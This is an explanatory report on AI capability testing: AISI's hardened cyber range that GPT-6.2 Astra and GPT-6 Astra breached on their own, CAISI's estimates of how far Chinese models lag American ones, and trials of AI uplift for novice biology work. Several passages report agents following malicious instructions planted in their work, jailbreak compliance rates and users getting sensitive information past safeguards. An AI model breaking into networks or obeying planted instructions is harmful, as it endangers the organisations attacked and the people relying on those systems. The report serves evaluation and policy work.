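AISI built the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and NCSC helped review the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether models can find and use a way into a well-designed company network by themselves. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. The models got an objective but no instructions on how to reach it.

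GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts only about one time in 20, though a perfect score doesn't prove that a model always succeeds.

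AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time AISI ran them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," he added, as Constantin reports. He gave no date, so nobody can score this as a forecast, but it underestimated the models' progress, as the doubling-time estimates did. It shows how hard it is to build tests that stay difficult for new models. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they slightly more than double in the five months AISI spends building a range.

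Both newer models succeeded every time they finished, so time and cost are more useful than the success rate for comparing them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest attempt, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures may matter more to a security official than the perfect success rate, because they affect how many networks an attacker with a fixed budget could try to breach.

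Short tests had shown a much smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, compared the two in September 2026. On short network attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. They scored 52% and 51% on avoiding detection, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. One model always succeeded on Zero Energy and the other never did, but an official who saw only these scores might have expected them to do about equally well.

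Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with Zero Energy, but it may not, because "hardened" has no agreed definition and the two organisations used different targets and perhaps different versions of the model. Irregular's test may also have drawn out less of what the model could do.

AISI's technical report discusses the limits of the result at length, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Zero Energy had software that blocks some attacks automatically, but no security team or AI system to investigate alerts or remove the intruder. A competent team would have had time to notice an attack lasting 15 hours. AISI had also turned off some built-in Windows protections because they worked badly with the technology it used to simulate the computers, and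 the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

These choices made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. The result could therefore overstate or understate how well a model would do against a real network. Real networks are bigger and give an intruder more to work through, but they also contain forgotten accounts and unsecured old machines, which Zero Energy lacked.

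The most awkward problem was a wrongly configured router in the range. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems before they could reach the protected internal ones, but the router let them skip that step. The score therefore overstates how well they would do against the network AISI meant to build. However, real companies often make configuration mistakes too. A government institute, a specialist company and an intelligence agency's cyber centre all failed to prevent this one, which gives no reason to expect ordinary firms to do better.

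AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the model could all improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The same day, NCSC thought the result serious enough to call for a response from organisations.

AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is some evidence that the models meet the second criterion, but it can't establish the first because it is a single simulated network.

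Evidence from real systems is scarcer. In one case, AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a working computer system, and one found a way for an ordinary user to access other people's work and data. The discovery cost less than £150 in tokens. The route had five steps, and finding it took much the same skills that the cyber ranges test. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they had seen it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

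## How many months behind: comparing Chinese and American models

Britain's AISI has mostly reported what individual models can do, while much of the work published by CAISI, the American centre, measures how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. In May 2026 CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. That fairly summarises its own tests, but a different choice of tests reduces the estimate to two months, and the lag in cyber capability is probably shorter than the overall lag.

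The lag matters for security because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. An attacker can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model. If an American company restricts a dangerous model to a small group of users, the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a comparable one.

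### From test scores to months

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and assumes that

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the table of successes and failures. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. A model that solves half of a hard set of tasks gets a higher θ than one that solves half of an easy set.

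For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within each domain, to each benchmark. Without these weights, a programming benchmark with 489 problems would count for far more than a mathematics test with 30.

CAISI reports capability in points, scaled so that 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the ratio of their odds is

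10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* confuses odds with probability. It describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which is impossible if the model already solves it half the time.

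To turn points into months, CAISI looks for when an American model had a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also fits a straight trend line to each country's frontier models and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines. In May, this was also about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that a model counts as frontier if it beats every earlier model from the same country, and that the lines start with the first reasoning model, o1.

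If GPT-5 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, American models were gaining roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error of 28 points on each score equals only about half a month. But the lag in months also depends on how fast American models improve. If they gained 110 points a month, a gap of 460 points would be a lag of about four months, even though DeepSeek would be just as far behind on every task. A shrinking lag therefore doesn't prove that Chinese models are getting closer in capability.

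The lag also grows by a month every month until the next strong Chinese model appears. DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached the level of GPT-5, which was ten months old by mid-June 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, then released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Measured by release dates, the lag fell from ten months to six. An estimate made on the day of a Chinese release will therefore usually make the lag look shorter than it is on average.

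### What the single score hides

CAISI's results on individual benchmarks vary much more than a single score suggests. The last column of this table gives the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds to DeepSeek's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture the flag) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
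| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

None of these ratios comes near 14. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty shrinks an odds ratio, which may explain much of the discrepancy. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, which DeepSeek solves 95% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. If GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times better on every task, it solves the easy ones 99.6% of the time and the hard ones 42% of the time, for an average of 71%. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages is only about 2.4, because GPT-5.5 has almost no room to improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

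The variation that the one-parameter model doesn't explain matters more to officials. The model assumes that the gap between two AI systems is the same on every kind of task, so it cannot represent a system that is good at mathematics and poor at cyber attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but its overall score was 199 points lower because it did much worse on PortBench, capture the flag and abstract puzzles. The score of 800 points would mislead both an official worried about hospital networks and one worried about mathematics research.

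The size of the gap in CAISI's table depends heavily on which benchmarks are compared. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by an average of two percentage points on the three mathematics tests and 35 on the first three benchmarks in the table above. The mathematics tests are nearly useless for measuring the gap because both models solve almost every problem.

### Eight months, two months or a near-tie

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
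|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading public American models, five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | The same model, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| AISI | Open models and the frontier, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American models, general performance | 6% |
| Stanford's 2026 AI Index | Leading models on public leaderboards | Near-tie |

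The eight-month and two-month figures both describe the general capability of V4 Pro, but they are based on different tests. DeepSeek's technical report used benchmarks on which the model did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. CAISI's suite included tests that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI's figure of eight months is the better estimate because DeepSeek had an obvious reason to show its model at its best, although CAISI's figure could still be too high.

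AISI's estimate, by contrast, covers open models from any country and only their performance on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that the gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, and that AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 also suggests a shorter lag in cyber than overall. GLM-5.2's cyber capability resembled that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while its overall capability matched that of a model released six months earlier.

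Leaderboards differ in what they measure and how they measure it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap fell to 6%, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models program on their own. In CAISI's testing on PortBench, the same model scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Both results concern programming, but a model can be very good at the tasks on a public leaderboard and much weaker at rewriting unfamiliar programs.

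To convert a percentage gap into months, you need to know how fast scores are rising. A 6-point gap is six months on a test where the best models gain one point a month, and one month on a test where they gain six. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of around 3%. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Both figures can be right if scores are rising slowly.

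All these comparisons also exclude models that nobody outside the companies can test. CAISI's May estimate covered only publicly released models, so it left out the restricted Mythos Preview. The lag behind the best American model in existence was therefore probably longer than eight months.

The gap may be shorter for an attacker. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the American models' capability with their system-level safeguards off, as AISI did. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks. A criminal who can't get past an American company's safeguards might find a Chinese model more useful, even if it is several months behind.

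### Objections to CAISI's tests

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that called the May evaluation a "hit piece" in its title. Critics there argued that undisclosed tests such as PortBench put open-weight models at a disadvantage because their developers can't prepare for them. CAISI defends such tests on the grounds that they can't have leaked into anybody's training data. It also says that it fixed the suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results.

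CAISI's argument is stronger. OpenAI couldn't openly prepare GPT-5.5 for PortBench either, and a test that rewards preparation is a poor measure of how a model will handle new work. Secrecy also can't explain the whole gap, because the widest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. However, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% on that test from a subset of the tasks, which weakens the result. Outsiders also can't check whether PortBench's tasks are fair, and CAISI describes the test only briefly.

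Fixing the suite in advance prevents evaluators from choosing benchmarks after seeing the results, but the suite can still favour one side. Giving each domain equal weight is also a choice. Abstract reasoning had only one benchmark among the nine whose scores CAISI published, and DeepSeek happened to do badly on it. If that was the only benchmark in its domain, it counted three times as much as each of the mathematics tests.

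CAISI has a stake in the answer. Its parent agency, NIST, says its duties include assessing "the state of international SI competition" and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". When the first DeepSeek report came out, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". It is less clear which way this would bias the estimate, because a long lag makes American companies and the government that supports them look good, while a short one strengthens the case for export controls and for CAISI's budget.

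The reports also include findings that someone trying to discredit the Chinese models would have left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also checked its setup by reproducing some of both developers' published scores. Deliberate sabotage of the Chinese results therefore looks unlikely, though this evidence doesn't prove that the choice of benchmarks was neutral.

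### The series of reports

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, did not give the lag in months. NIST stressed security as well as the gap of more than 20% of tasks in software and cyber. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, an attack called hijacking. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, versus 8% for the American models.

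The next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in the spring. Digital Today reported that it scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, and a gap of that size is roughly a threefold improvement in the odds.

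GLM-5.2 seemed to cut the lag from eight months to six, but the change is less certain than the dates suggest. CAISI published scores for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead on only one, capture the flag, where it scored 39% against 32%. It was slightly behind on PortBench. CAISI had also changed the suite, dropping abstract reasoning and adding ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs code in Chrome and has to build an attack. Fixing the suite in advance for each report doesn't guarantee that results are comparable across reports. Security had improved more clearly, since none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

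In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST published the results a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let people download it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Earlier that month CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on it, with a standard error of about one point, so a difference in setup may have changed GLM-5.2's score by about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

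Kimi K3's aggregate cyber score comes entirely from ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, all involving flaws in one piece of software. The other models' scores come from more tasks across several benchmarks. NIST discloses this and gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but the wider margin accounts only for the small number of tasks, not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of attack.

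The joint assessment also shows how much a lag depends on the milestone. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. On average it reached step 17 of 32, about as far as the five-month-old Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench it never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, which the best models achieved on about half the tasks. The length of its lag on that milestone was therefore still unknown.

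Z.ai released GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives the CyberGym scores as 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Z.ai also reported 54% on ExploitBench, more than double its previous model's score. That is close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently.

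Government testers confirmed a large improvement in GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Irregular found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, although it set a record for an open model by completing three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

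Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, had expected Mythos Preview to be followed by models with a similar ability to build complete attacks by themselves, and they consider GLM-5.3 one of these. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its opinion isn't neutral, but the ExploitBench scores support it. On this evidence, defenders had about four months between Mythos Preview's limited release and the release of a comparable model with much weaker safeguards. That is at the short end of AISI's range and half CAISI's headline figure.

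A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the overall lag between Chinese and American models at three to 12 months. The report, which 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) carried in Chinese translation, also recommends that the government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after the model's release. Three days is probably too short for tests like these, since a single attempt at a large cyber range can take most of a day and testers need many attempts.

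By the end of the year, the centre's series of reports had fallen behind new Chinese releases. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of the centre's reports.

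## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology and chemistry

A model can attack a practice network by itself, but in biology and chemistry a person still has to do most of the work by hand. A model's own score therefore doesn't show how much it would help that person, so researchers have run controlled trials in which some people work with AI and others work without it. Models began to beat experts on AISI's written biology questions in 2024, but the largest laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025, found no significant benefit for novices. That trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and most of the models it used are now well over a year old.

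### From questions to the laboratory

The evidence forms a ladder, from quizzes for models up to experiments with people.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows facts and methods | Whether anyone could use the answers |
| Troubleshooting and planning tests | Whether the model can explain a failed experiment or write workable instructions | Whether a person could follow the advice |
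| Planning trials | How much better people's written plans are with AI | Hands-on skill |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people succeed at the bench more often with AI | Getting materials and setting up a laboratory |

None of these tests measures whether anyone intends to do harm. Planning trials also leave out hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down.

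For its most basic test, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or similar experience set baselines of 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first passed the biology baseline at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored roughly 61%, which is 60% higher than the baseline. For chemistry, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says only that models were "fast catching up".

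A baseline of 38% suggests that the questions were very hard or covered more subjects than one specialist knows. AISI also counted some people with at least four years in biosecurity policy as experts. A model that passes the baseline has therefore beaten a typical member of this group, but it may not match a specialist in every subject.

AISI says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory, so it also tests troubleshooting. Experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions. A model first beat experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did so, the best by almost 90%. On questions that included photographs, such as those of equipment, models didn't overtake experts until mid-2025. Models first wrote feasible instructions for AISI's test experiments in late 2024, and AISI had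 some of these carried out in a laboratory to check its scoring.

Epoch AI found that most multiple-choice tests of biological risk have saturated quickly, so newer tests try to measure scientific judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked models to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. But the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so a model could lose marks for choosing a sensible alternative.

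According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's newest models are also tested on predicting the results of 21 unpublished experiments. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools whose developers withheld details.

### Trials on paper

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first planning trials, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of experts played attackers and planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Walsh (2024) reports that there were 15 teams of three. AI CERTs reports that they had up to 80 hours, and that teams with a model produced plans that scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale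 than those of teams without one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

Walsh warned against treating that finding as conclusive, and the small number of teams alone is a good reason for caution. According to AI CERTs, RAND gave some teams only the internet and the others one of two models. If the split was even, each of the three conditions had five teams, and one team that scored five points above the others would raise its condition's average by a point. Differences like that could easily have hidden a real benefit of half a point.

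Anthropic ran its own trials to compare AI with the internet, the easiest alternative for an attacker to use. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as saying that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, received "much higher scores" and made far fewer critical errors.

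With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for any of the six other developers it covered.

In its planning trial, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The effect is clear, but an odds ratio doesn't show how many people succeeded. The same ratio would imply a 54% success rate with AI if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, but only about 9% if 2% had.

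*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background, and each worked only with AI or only without it. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

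The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most of the problems wrong. (Since 17% is 3.4 times 5%, the reported multiple is probably a ratio of odds.) The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

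More troublingly, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. The novices evidently weren't using the models as well as they could be used, so a trial can understate what a more practised user would achieve. Safeguards didn't slow the novices much either, since about 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

### The largest laboratory trial

Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study by the nonprofit Active Site, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76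 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received all the equipment and materials but no instructions. The scientists who judged their results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Together, these tasks represent the work of building a virus. The trial used a harmless virus.

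| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant effect.

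Some of the other results favoured AI. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner on average, and they were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. This result calls for some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately. Even if AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

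AI use in the comparison group probably doesn't explain the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the group without AI may use it after hours or come across it in search results, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network. Four people in the internet group later admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

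AISI has also done laboratory studies, and its account suggests that models help more. It says that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI's summary doesn't give success rates for a comparison group, so it doesn't show uplift. People who consult a model more may also be more determined. In the Active Site trial, heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

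### How a trial misses a real effect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Active Site planned for 90% power with about 75 people in each group, assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded than it had assumed, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the outcome. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead of the group without AI.

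If AI had doubled the odds of success, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only 36% of the time. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂:

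n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.64 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.124, n is a little over 300, about four times as many people as Active Site had.

The result still surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. Experts had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, but the biology experts in this survey overestimated how much it would help with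 lab work.

The trial contradicts the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would succeed. It doesn't rule out the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate. The forecast ratio was 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), and the trial's confidence interval extends to 2.62. An official could fairly conclude that AI had not turned most novices into competent virologists in mid-2025, but would be wrong to conclude that AI doesn't help.

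### Last year's models

Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to METR (2026). One of METR's researchers helped run the trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By August, Anthropic was reporting that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks and found that lack of practical skill was only part of the problem, though a newer model might still be no better at helping people who lack it. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing any practical work. Of the 60 people with AI who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right materials. Only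 12 finished the task, so poor technique looked like the main obstacle.

Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but the newer models' better answers to old questions don't show how novices would do with them.

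Results on cyber attacks have already gone out of date in this way. RAND found no significant uplift when people used 2025 models on hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later concluded that AI from April 2026 makes hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. However, AI agents can do hacking tasks themselves, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells.

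### Are high test scores warning enough?

Some researchers think the written tests are already enough evidence of the risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. Critics usually reply that a novice would lack tacit knowledge.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. The paper cites the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. If the remaining barrier is a few weeks of practice, a model that supplies the expert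 knowledge has removed most of the difficulty.

The Active Site trial partly supports this argument, since 55% of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, more than the trial's designers had expected. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, with all materials provided. Students in a competition generally have teachers and teammates, so their success is weaker evidence of what a person could do alone.

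The best argument for requiring laboratory evidence is that high test scores have already been misleading once. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on such tests, but people who used them did no better on the main measure than people who did not. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

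Test scores can still show a danger that a trial misses, because a trial's results also depend on how well participants use AI. In Active Site's trial, the participants with AI had four hours of training in using the models, and two-fifths of them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Later users may be more skilled or need less skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some equipment failures, and nobody has measured how much it would help a novice.

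It is reasonable to demand laboratory proof through more and larger trials, but much less reasonable to treat one inconclusive trial of old models as reassurance. The forecasters were fairly restrained in their response to the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and they said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

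METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about a fifth of the annual budget reported for the US testing centre, and METR says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. METR also wants trials that test whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons. These would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. There is even less evidence of this kind for chemistry, since none of these trials tested hands-on chemistry, which Active Site lists as a skill that future trials could cover.

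## Why test scores understate or overstate capability

Trials with people can miss a real benefit because the participants don't use the model well. Testers can make the same mistake in automated tests and miss a real capability. In AISI's cyber tests, the largest error with a published size comes from testers' poor use of the model, and it makes models look much weaker than they are. Leaked questions, simplified tests and cheating raise scores, by amounts that are harder to measure.

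### Too few tokens

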